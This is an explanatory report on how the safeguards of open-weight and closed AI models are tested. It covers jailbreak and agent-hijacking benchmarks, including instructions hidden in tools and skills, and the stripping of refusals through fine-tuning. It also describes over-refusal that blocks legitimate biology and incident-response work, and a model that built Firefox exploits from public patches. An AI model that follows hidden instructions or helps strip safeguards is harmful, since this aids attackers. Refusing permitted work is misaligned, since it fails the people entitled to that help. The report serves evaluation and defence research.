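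That design is open to several objections. A ratio of 12 could come from 60% against 5% or from 12% against 1%, and the difference would matter a great deal to a company choosing an agent. A jailbreak may work on one model and fail on another for reasons unrelated to the general strength of their safeguards. The evaluation also compared one Chinese developer with American ones, so it could not separate DeepSeek's own choices from anything that Chinese or open-weight developers have in common. GLM-5.2 lends some support to this last objection, because it is also Chinese and open-weight but still refused most malicious requests under the most effective of 30 jailbreaks.

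GLM-5.3 did worse than its predecessor in a test by Anthropic. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same attacks never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen safety controls, so either the extra work had little effect on these techniques or it mostly protected Z.ai's hosted service. Anthropic was testing a competitor and could have prepared its own safeguards for simple attacks, so other evaluators would need to repeat the test with attacks that Anthropic didn't choose.

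Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, a one-person audit published by Anzen Research, got a different ranking from a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. On StrongReject, where a lower score means more resistance, the scores were:

- DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight): 0.032
- Kimi K3 (open-weight): 0.048
- GPT-4o (closed): 0.053
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed): 0.203

By this measure, the two open-weight models were the most resistant and Anthropic's model was the least, possibly because the StrongReject prompts are public and any developer can train a model to refuse them. An attacker who adapts to the model is harder to prepare for. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), commissioned from Superagent.sh, used both standard benchmarks and an automated attacker that adapted to each model. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than all three open-weight models on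 both, and by a wide margin against the automated attacker.

A closed release doesn't guarantee robust safeguards. According to The Next Web, the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of *universal jailbreaks*, each of which works on many different harmful requests, across two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The count is hard to interpret because it depends on how long FAR.AI searched and whether it counted close variants separately. It also doesn't show whether closed or open-weight models are easier to jailbreak, because that would require the same search on open-weight models.

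### Hijacked agents

CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 and other models, with four attacker tasks and three places to hide the instructions. For each of the 12 combinations, it used whichever attack had worked best on that model in earlier trials. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2.

A developer can train against published attacks, so CAISI also ran an automated system that kept writing new ones for each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of this than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models. CAISI repeated the process five times per model, but with only one attacker task and one hiding place for the attack. This is reasonable evidence that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models in that scenario, but weaker evidence about hijacking in general.

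DTap is much broader. Chen and colleagues built more than 50 simulated environments, modelled on services such as PayPal, Slack and Google Workspace, and wrote 3,876 attack tasks for them. In the *direct* tasks, a malicious user tells the agent to do something harmful. In the *indirect* tasks, an outsider hides instructions in an environment, a tool or a *skill* (a package of instructions that an agent loads for a particular job).

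The ranking depends on whether the attack is direct or indirect. Direct attacks succeeded most often against DeepSeek V4 Pro running in the OpenClaw scaffold, at 59.6%. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents built on open-weight models follow instructions well but are worse at recognising malicious intent. For indirect attacks, the most vulnerable agents were those built with Google's Agent Development Kit, at 55.7%, which apparently ran on Google's closed Gemini models. Claude Code was the most robust agent overall, but attacks on it succeeded more than 25% of the time.

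These figures describe whole agents, including their scaffolds. OpenClaw resisted instructions hidden in tools much better than the OpenAI and Google toolkits, so some of an agent's strength or weakness may come from the scaffold. Chen and colleagues developed each attack against a stand-in agent and then used it on the others. An attacker who tuned the attack to the real target would probably succeed more often.

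*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) also reports that open-weight models fared worst. The tracker, which covers AI safety risks, found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents.

### A product against a component

In CAISI's safeguard and hijacking tests, the closed models had their developers' filters and the open-weight models had none. A simple example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that two developers each train a model to refuse 70% of harmful requests, and that one of them adds a filter that catches 90% of the requests that get through:

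- Model alone: 30% of harmful requests succeed
- Model with filter: 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, or 3%

A test of the two models as shipped would show the unfiltered one complying with ten times as many harmful requests, even though their developers had trained them equally well.

The argument for CAISI's method is that it tests each model as users get it. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets a model without a filter, and someone who subscribes to Claude gets a filter they can't switch off. Closed developers have put a lot of work into classifiers and monitoring, and a test that turned these off would ignore protections that stop people from misusing the models. A hostile user will pick the available version of a model with the fewest safeguards.

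That user doesn't need powerful hardware. Agarwal used Kimi K3's official weights through Together, a hosting company, without an outside filter.

The argument against this method is that it compares American models and their filters with GLM-5.2 alone. Z.ai can add safeguards to its own hosted service, which CAISI didn't test. A hospital or bank that deploys GLM-5.2 can also add a filter, such as Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from the French developer Mistral that screens text and images. CAISI's results therefore don't show what customers of a well-run service would encounter. They also don't show whether American developers train their models to refuse more reliably than Chinese developers do, because the American scores reflect both training and filters.

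The case for CAISI's method is stronger than the case against it when the concern is misuse by a determined attacker, since a filter that the attacker can avoid offers little protection. The comparison is a poor guide for judging developers or choosing a model to deploy. Testing the closed models with their filters off, and the open-weight models on their developers' own services, would separate the effects of the models from those of their filters. CAISI measured the capabilities of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards disabled, so it had part of what it needed for the first test, but it published no refusal rates from that setup.

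A product and a component can also differ in how much of the model's output users see. Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, and the Ubicloud study gives the content of these *thinking traces* as one reason for the gap it found. Companies that sell closed models often hide or summarise the traces, while anyone running an open-weight model can read them in full. If a model works out a harmful answer in its trace and then declines to give it, an evaluator who reads only the reply will record a refusal. For an open-weight model, an evaluator who also reads the trace will correctly record a failure, because users can read the harmful answer there.

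### When the filter belongs to the host

An evaluator who tests an open-weight model through someone else's service can make the opposite mistake and credit the model with the host's filter. Agarwal's audit ran Kimi K3 in two setups with XSTest, a set of unsafe requests and harmless ones that superficially resemble them:

| | Moonshot's own service, filter on, reasoning on | Official weights at Together, no filter, reasoning off |
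|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 70% | 4% |
| Unsafe requests refused | 98% | 86.5% |

Moonshot's service returned empty replies to most of the harmless requests and to 93.1% of the questions from a multiple-choice biology test. A model's refusal usually includes an explanation, so an empty reply suggests that something outside the model stopped the request. Counting empty replies as refusals would have made Kimi K3 appear extremely cautious, when its weights behaved in almost the opposite way on harmless requests.

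If the filter explains the whole change, it was crude, because it cut the share of unsafe requests answered from 13.5% to 2% but raised the share of harmless requests refused from 4% to 70%.

The audit is weak evidence for the exact figures. Agarwal worked alone, and the two setups also differed in whether the model reasoned before answering, so the filter may not account for all of the change. The refusal figures in a table at the end of the audit differ from those in the main text, and the audit doesn't reconcile them. The empty replies are the most convincing part because identifying them doesn't require judging what counts as a refusal.

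Filters can distort capability scores in the same way. In Agarwal's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 26.4% on the biology test, about the same as guessing among four options, because a filter blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions. Sonnet answered 65.1% of the other 516 correctly.

### Openness, country, developer or date

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards can't show why the American models did better, because all the American models tested were closed and all the Chinese ones were open-weight. *RefusalBench* compares a more varied group of models. It tests them with questions about biological research, from harmless to dangerous, and three AI judges decide whether each reply is a refusal. Its main measure is Youden's J, the share of dangerous prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model scores 1 if it refuses every dangerous prompt and no harmless ones,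 and 0 if it refuses everything or nothing.

Adding the harmless refusal rate back to J gives the dangerous refusal rate, to within about a point:

| Model | Developer's country | Weights | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | US | Closed | 100% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | Closed | 96% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | Closed | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | US | Closed | 100% | 58% |
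| Claude Opus 4.7 | US | Closed | 100% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | US | Closed | 10% | 4% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | US | Closed | 9% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | US | Open | 93% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US | Open | 1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | Open | 1% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | Open | 100% | 91% |
| GLM-5 | China | Open | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | Open | 1% | 0% |

Whether a model is open-weight or closed explains little of the difference in these results. Closed models refused from 9% to 100% of the dangerous prompts, and open-weight models from 1% to 100%. NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra distinguished dangerous from harmless prompts better than any Claude or GPT model. Two of the three judges had changed by the time Nemotron was tested, so small differences between it and models tested earlier mean little, but its lead over the Claude and GPT models is large.

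Country of origin doesn't explain the differences any better. The American open-weight models range from 1% to 93%, and the Chinese ones cover roughly the same range. Comparing only American closed models with only Chinese open-weight ones would also have hidden how weak the safeguards on some American models are.

The developer matters more, but safeguards also vary between models from the same developer. GPT-5.5 refused every dangerous prompt, while GPT-5.4 Mini refused a tenth of them. OpenAI may have seen less need to restrict a smaller model that knows less biology. An evaluator who picked GPT-5.4 Mini to represent closed models would conclude that GLM-5 had much stronger safeguards, and one who picked GPT-5.5 would conclude the opposite.

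Newer models do not consistently have stronger safeguards. DeepSeek V3.2 refused 1% of dangerous prompts, down from 14% for the earlier DeepSeek R1. Anthropic's safeguards were stricter on harmless prompts in Opus 4.7 than in Opus 4.6, but did not improve on dangerous prompts because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them. Release dates can still skew a comparison between models, since a developer that has had more time to study a published jailbreak is more likely to have trained against it.

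Kimi K2.6's figures may have the same problem as Kimi K3's. In *RefusalBench*, Kimi K2.6 refused 95% of dual-use prompts, while GLM-5 refused 9%. But when CAISI ran the weights itself, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models. Kimi K2.6 was in CAISI's safeguard and hijacking tests, and if it took the biology test, it answered more questions than GLM-5.2, which reverses the order in *RefusalBench*. A filter on the service that *RefusalBench* used would explain the reversal, but the questions also differed and GLM-5.2 is newer than GLM-5.

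Refusal rates also don't predict resistance to attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro is near the top of *RefusalBench*, but it is one of the models in which FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks. A model can refuse plainly dangerous questions almost every time and still answer them when someone disguises them. How much effort a developer puts into a particular model seems to explain most of the variation in trained refusals. Openness instead affects whether any safeguards outside the weights back up those refusals.

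### The cost of refusing legitimate work

A model could get a perfect score on most refusal and jailbreak tests by refusing everything, so some evaluators also measure *false refusals*. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* includes legitimate security questions that a model should answer, and *RefusalBench* includes harmless biology prompts. GPT-5.5 refused the biology prompts in about 136 of 235 attempts (58%), while Grok 4.20 refused them in about 7.

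Youden's J gives a percentage point of missed dangers the same weight as a percentage point of false refusals, which is debatable. Opus 4.7 scores only 0.23 because it refuses so many harmless prompts, while GLM-5 scores 0.73 even though it answered about a quarter of the dangerous ones. Someone worried mainly about a pandemic could reasonably prefer Opus 4.7, and a biologist doing ordinary work could reasonably prefer GLM-5. J also leaves out the dual-use prompts, where the developers' policies differ most. Opus 4.6 refused all of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17%.

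Safeguards sometimes block the people they are meant to protect. In July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to fight off an attacker after a commercial frontier model had refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Incident responders have to analyze malicious code, and a classifier may be unable to distinguish this work from an attack. GLM-5.2 helps with exploits without requiring a reason, which counts against it in CAISI's test but was useful here.

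Account bans hinder attackers in a similar way, but refusal tests don't measure them. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access for "prohibitive biological use" after he sent it biology test questions as part of the audit. His logs contain no replies that OpenAI had refused or cut short because of the flag, so a refusal test would have scored the service as fully cooperative until the ban. The ban might have been the most effective safeguard against a real attacker.

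## Experiments that remove safeguards before testing

Before testing an open-weight model, some evaluators remove its refusals or train it to be as dangerous as they can. In these experiments, refusals have usually been easy to remove, and the model has kept most of its knowledge.

### Why a refusal score is only a lower bound

A refusal test covers only the released version of a model, so it measures the least help that a person planning harm can get from the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that developers of earlier open-weight models estimated harm by counting refusals. The released version of their own model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, scored zero on a set of long questions about biological weapons because it refused to answer. After they trained it to comply and improved its ability in biology, it beat their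 approximate expert score of 20%.

Removing refusals can also be cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, so many users wouldn't have to do the work themselves. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so a company that adapts a model for customer service may weaken them by accident. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include malicious fine-tuning.

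Refusals that a skilled attacker can remove may still stop people who act on impulse or lack the skill. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the trade-off between the opportunistic misuse that refusals deter and the trouble they cause defenders. Suppose that opportunistic misuse of a model would do 100 units of harm a year, and that refusals would deter 30% of it but add 10 units of harm by blocking security work. The refusals would then reduce harm by a net 20 units a year, even if every determined attacker removed them.

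### The safety gap and model size

Dombrowski and colleagues measured the safety gap in five of Meta's Llama-3 models and five of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Their Safety Gap Toolkit runs the same tests on each model before and after removing its refusals.

The researchers measured compliance using 1,111 dangerous questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. An AI model wrote the questions, a classifier discarded the harmless ones, and an AI grader judged whether each reply complied. They measured ability as accuracy on nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions from the same fields. For each question, they took the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer, so they got an answer even if the model's most likely reply was a refusal. Effective dangerous capability is compliance multiplied by accuracy.

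On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama-3 model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, but after removal, compliance rose to as much as 95%. The table applies those two compliance rates to the smallest and largest models to show how the gap grows, although the models' actual rates varied.

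| | Smallest Llama-3 model | Largest Llama-3 model |
|---|---|---|
| As shipped | 55% × 5% = 2.8% | 85% × 5% = 4.3% |
| After removal | 55% × 95% = 52.3% | 85% × 95% = 80.8% |
| Safety gap | 49.5 points | 76.5 points |

An evaluator who tested only the shipped versions would find almost no difference between the two. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern: effective dangerous capability was roughly constant across model sizes with safeguards in place, but grew with size once they were removed. Llama-3.3-70B was the exception, complying much more often than the other models even as shipped.

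Random guessing would score 25% on these questions, so the table probably understates how quickly the gap grows. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, a score of 55% means it knows about 40% of the answers, and a score of 85% means it knows about 80%. Corrected for guessing in this way, the gap doubles from 36 points to 72.

The gap in the table also doesn't account for any usefulness a model loses when its safeguards are removed. One of the toolkit's two removal methods lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops in larger models. The other method barely changed quality, so an attacker may be able to avoid the loss.

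Dombrowski and colleagues caution that they tested only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues add that results can depend on the settings an evaluator chooses, and that most research has covered fine-tuning and neglected other ways of altering a model. A score measured after safeguards are removed is therefore still a lower bound, though usually much higher than the refusal score.

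Evidence from newer models suggests that size alone doesn't prevent refusals from being removed. Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without lowering its score on a graduate-level science exam. Researchers have since shown that refusals can also be removed from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, although models modified this way sometimes perform worse or change in unrelated ways. None of this work repeats the comparison across sizes, so it doesn't show whether the gap has kept growing at the same rate.

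A counter-terrorism pilot in July 2026 tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 replies. Third parties had removed the safeguards from two of the models, and these two complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. Across the whole sample, the models fully refused 57% of requests. In another 15% of cases, they first refused or warned the user, then supplied the content anyway. Each request got one attempt with no follow-up, so even the models with intact safeguards might have complied more often with a persistent user. The pilot included only two models without safeguards, and their compliance doesn't establish that their answers were correct.

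For hacking, there are often few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ExploitBench tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of UK AISI's network attacks, so the safety gap on these tests is close to zero.

### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Developers can go further than removing a model's refusals by also training it to be more capable in a dangerous field before testing it. OpenAI did both to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models whose weights it published on 5 August 2025. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

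OpenAI asked whether an attacker could push the model to "High" capability, as defined in its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices enough help to create known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what people could already do with other open-weight models.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's tools for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. To remove refusals, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests.

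For biology, they trained the model to search the web while it reasoned and gave it specialist questions from public and private collections. In early tests, the model trailed experts most at correcting laboratory procedures, so they added procedures with deliberate errors for it to find. The table compares the resulting model with OpenAI's closed o3, three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and human experts.

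| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals | Compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge: know-how that is hard to find in print | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 | Below their consensus score of 80% |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below the baseline of 54% |
| Gryphon Free Response: long questions about biological weapons | Worse | Level with all three, within the margin of error | Above the approximate baseline of 20% |
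| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | Worse | Significantly better | Below the baseline of 36.4% |

The one-point lead over o3 means little because OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which reports results for the release version instead of a near-final one, puts o3 first on the same test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* gives the difference as 1.2 points.

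SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio's evaluation also included longer design tasks and manual probing, and the model card rates gpt-oss below o3 in reliability and depth overall.

The hacking experiment produced much less improvement. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges, gave it a command line and a browser, and blocked websites that contained solutions. Its score on a separate set of professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints.

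Most of the gains in biology had come from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped with hacking, because gpt-oss already didn't refuse those tasks and web pages contributed to progress only 4% of the time. Its failures were mostly general, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively as an agent, so training it on a few hundred more challenges made little difference.

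Wallace and colleagues also estimated what an attacker could gain from repeated attempts. They fitted the formula

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. Suppose p is 10% and α is 0.5. A hundred attempts then count as only ten independent ones, and the chance of success is 65%, when it would be over 99.9% if they were independent. On the real data, the formula predicted that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws in private could afford that many, but an intruder on a live network would probably attract attention.

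OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in biology or hacking. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. Their results contributed to the decision to publish the weights. They also warned that small gains from successive releases could eventually add up to a dangerous level.

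The hacking result, at least, doesn't hold for later models. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of UK AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten runs, without malicious fine-tuning.

### Which way the baselines lean

OpenAI gave gpt-oss biology training and a browser, but tested rival open-weight models without either, using jailbreaks to get past their refusals. This understates what an attacker could do with the rival models, because the attacker could train them further and go back to the original if that didn't help. The comparison therefore overstates how much gpt-oss added to what open-weight models could already do.

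Suppose the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 60% and a rival model without that fine-tuning scores 55%. Releasing gpt-oss appears to add 5 points, but it adds nothing if the same fine-tuning would bring the rival to 62%. Because this comparison is biased toward overstating what the release adds, OpenAI's conclusion is best supported on the tests where a rival matched gpt-oss without fine-tuning. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss led, and the study doesn't show whether it would still have led if the rival had been fine-tuned too.

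Wallace and colleagues also compared the released gpt-oss, without its browser, with rival models on more even terms. On most biology tests, at least one rival scored at or near the same level. But an attacker would have both the browser and the further training, so this comparison doesn't measure the worst case.

The closed baseline biases the comparison in the opposite direction, making gpt-oss seem to add less help for attackers. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent what an attacker could get from a closed model through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. They describe it as an upper bound. A real attacker would face refusals, monitoring and perhaps a ban, and would probably get less help than this baseline assumes.

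Suppose the helpful-only o3 scores 65%, but an attacker could get only 25% from the version OpenAI sells. A fine-tuned gpt-oss that scores 60% is then 5 points below the helpful-only o3 but 35 points above what the attacker could get before. If the attacker could break o3's safeguards completely, the helpful-only score would be the right baseline. The study doesn't measure how far a real attacker could get past those safeguards.

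Using a helpful-only o3 makes more sense for judging capability, because refusals then don't lower either model's score. But the study reports no malicious fine-tuning of o3, so gpt-oss may look closer to o3 than it would if both had received the same training. For hacking, OpenAI used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time, too rarely to affect the comparison much.

In biology, scoring below o3 also leaves a fairly narrow margin below OpenAI's High threshold. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, notes that o3 was close to that threshold and had beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests. OpenAI was already treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

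### METR's review and OpenAI's response

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise an early draft. METR's task was limited to suggesting additional tests or better ways to elicit dangerous capabilities, provided OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. METR says OpenAI reported adopting nine of them, but METR's table lists only eight as adopted. The difference may be an urgent recommendation that METR classed as only partly addressed.

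OpenAI changed the experiment in response to several recommendations. It corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, then retested all the models. On METR's recommendation, it included the deliberately flawed laboratory procedures in the training data. It also added results that separated refusals from lack of ability, and described its hypothetical attacker more clearly.

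OpenAI partly addressed the request for clear criteria for High capability. It replied that it decides through a holistic process, and later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not reveal the thresholds or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they have to trust OpenAI that this puts it below High.

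OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from the three reviewers, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. One urgent recommendation it rejected was to test how well open models could answer questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions, so the result would reveal little. That description of the questions is fair, but the reply doesn't address an obvious strategy, in which an attacker uses the stronger closed model for everything it will answer and an open-weight model for the rest.

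METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change. METR also notes that its review did not cover one route to misuse, in which a biology company retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publishes the result. An attacker could then start from a stronger model without needing a budget of millions.

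### Reporting results before and after safeguards

OpenAI's study gave results for gpt-oss with and without its refusals. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, propose that every frontier developer do this, for closed models as well as open ones. A test before safeguards estimates what the model could do in the worst case, and a test afterwards estimates how well the safeguards hold. They argue that the two results together lead to different release decisions:

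| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found without safeguards** | Hosted and open-weight release are both likely to be safe | Release may be safe, but the developer needs better safeguards for stronger models |
| **Dangerous capability found without safeguards** | Restricted hosted access may be safe; open weights are not | No release without stronger safeguards |

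For an open-weight release, what users can learn from the model matters much more than whether it refuses requests, because users can remove the refusals but can't easily be made to forget what they have learned.

Bowen and colleagues tried the idea on four closed models. They used about 400 harmless multiple-choice chemistry questions to estimate ability and 39 dangerous questions to estimate compliance. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75% on ability, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied on half of the dangerous questions, and the other three models complied on 10–15%, which is only four to six questions each.

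If the highest acceptable ability score were 60%, o1 would be suitable only for hosted access, while the Claude and Gemini models might be safe even with open weights. If it were 80%, all four might be suitable for release. METR's unanswered question about OpenAI's criteria matters because the decision depends on the chosen threshold. Bowen and colleagues present the scores as an illustration because they had no access to versions without safeguards and a short chemistry test can't establish that a model is safe.

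A March 2025 survey of published evaluations found that few companies reported results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for o1. Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, and Anthropic had tested versions of Claude that seldom refused but had not reported how well the finished safeguards worked. Meta had published a single sentence on whether Llama 3.1 helped with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek had published no safety evaluation of V3.

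Bowen and colleagues defend testing both a model's refusals and its hidden abilities against the objection that a developer needs to show only that the model can't do anything dangerous or that it reliably refuses to. They answer that weak refusals in a harmless model are a warning about its successor, and that developers need to know the worst case if a model is jailbroken or stolen. For open-weight models, reliable refusals aren't enough anyway, because users can remove them.

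Closed models have a related weakness when developers sell fine-tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning service. Companies usually screen the training data that customers submit, but Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers got around the screening. They also found that Google's Vertex AI service let customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models with no restrictions on the data.

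A refusal score for such a model is therefore also a lower bound. However, the developer can still end the customer's access, and removing safeguards from open weights is cheaper.

### Filtering the training data

Unlike refusal training, data filtering is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, and some filtered models resisted thousands of steps of later training. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it discarded many harmless documents.

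OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. It had not halved the biology data for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. Wallace and colleagues trained both models to stop refusing, then compared them. They found no sign that the reduction had made gpt-oss worse at biology.

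Halving a dataset may leave enough for a model to learn from. Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of filtering matter, and note that developers seldom publish enough of them for a precise comparison. In their reading of the evidence, filtering works better for a whole scientific field than for a narrow topic or a general tendency such as toxicity.

Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Moonshot's filtering lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the company's own hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from both the training data and the reinforcement learning environments, while trying to preserve general programming skill.

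The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, and cut the odds of success by a factor of about 2.2, but the filtered model still matched Claude Mythos 5 on UK AISI's simulated networks. The published figures also don't include a test after malicious fine-tuning. An attacker could try to restore the missing skill this way, using public hacking challenges as an easy source of training material.

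Filtering can also fail without any change to the weights. Casper and colleagues describe a model that knew little about biological threats but could answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or scientific paper. A model with a web browser might find such documents itself, or it might search badly, as human novices do. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

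### Resistance to tampering

Developers can also try to make a finished model hard to retrain, or to remove specific knowledge from it after training (*unlearning*). The inventors of these defences often report that their methods withstand hostile training on thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

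*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested whether a developer could delete a dangerous capability after an evaluation had found it. The deletion had to withstand hostile fine-tuning and edits that stop the model from refusing requests, and it had to leave the model's other skills, including related ones, intact. None of the methods met all these requirements. The experiments used harmless stand-ins, such as recalling facts and running code, so results for real weapons knowledge could differ.

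No defence built into a model's weights can stop an attacker who has the resources to train a new model from scratch, so the realistic aim is to make tampering expensive. Casper and colleagues doubt that current methods achieve even this, because thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle, but they consider it unclear how much that would help defenders.

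## Reports of real-world use and misuse

Attackers use both open-weight and closed models, according to threat reports and files recovered from a hacker. These sources can't show which kind attackers use more, because misuse of closed models is much easier to notice. Experiments on real software give more direct evidence of what an attacker could do with a downloaded model.

### Turning Firefox fixes into attacks

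When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the new source code before users receive the update. Anyone who recognises the fix can work out what the flaw was and attack people who still have the old version. Security researchers call the time between publication and update the *patch gap*.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study from Epoch AI, tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in Firefox after their fixes became public but before they reached the stable release. The study imitated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model received a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and everything that was public by that version's release day. The researchers told it to look for fixes missing from the stable release,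 then left it to work alone. Mozilla describes security fixes as ordinary improvements, so GLM-5.3 first had to recognise them. It then had to choose which flaws to use and build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

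The $1,000 doesn't include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic offline environment, or at least $17,000 per version. A real attacker could probably skip some of that preparation, so a first attack might cost between the two figures, and later ones closer to $1,000.

Firefox has about 200 million users, and these were the versions they were offered at the time. The task was also more realistic than ExploitBench, where the model receives the relevant patch and doesn't have to find it. But the experiment had no victims, and a criminal would also have to lure people to the page, avoid detection and use whatever they stole.

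The six successes are also not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same unpublished second flaw. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. They expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. Their attempts on Google's Chrome failed, despite about another $100,000 spent on computing. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

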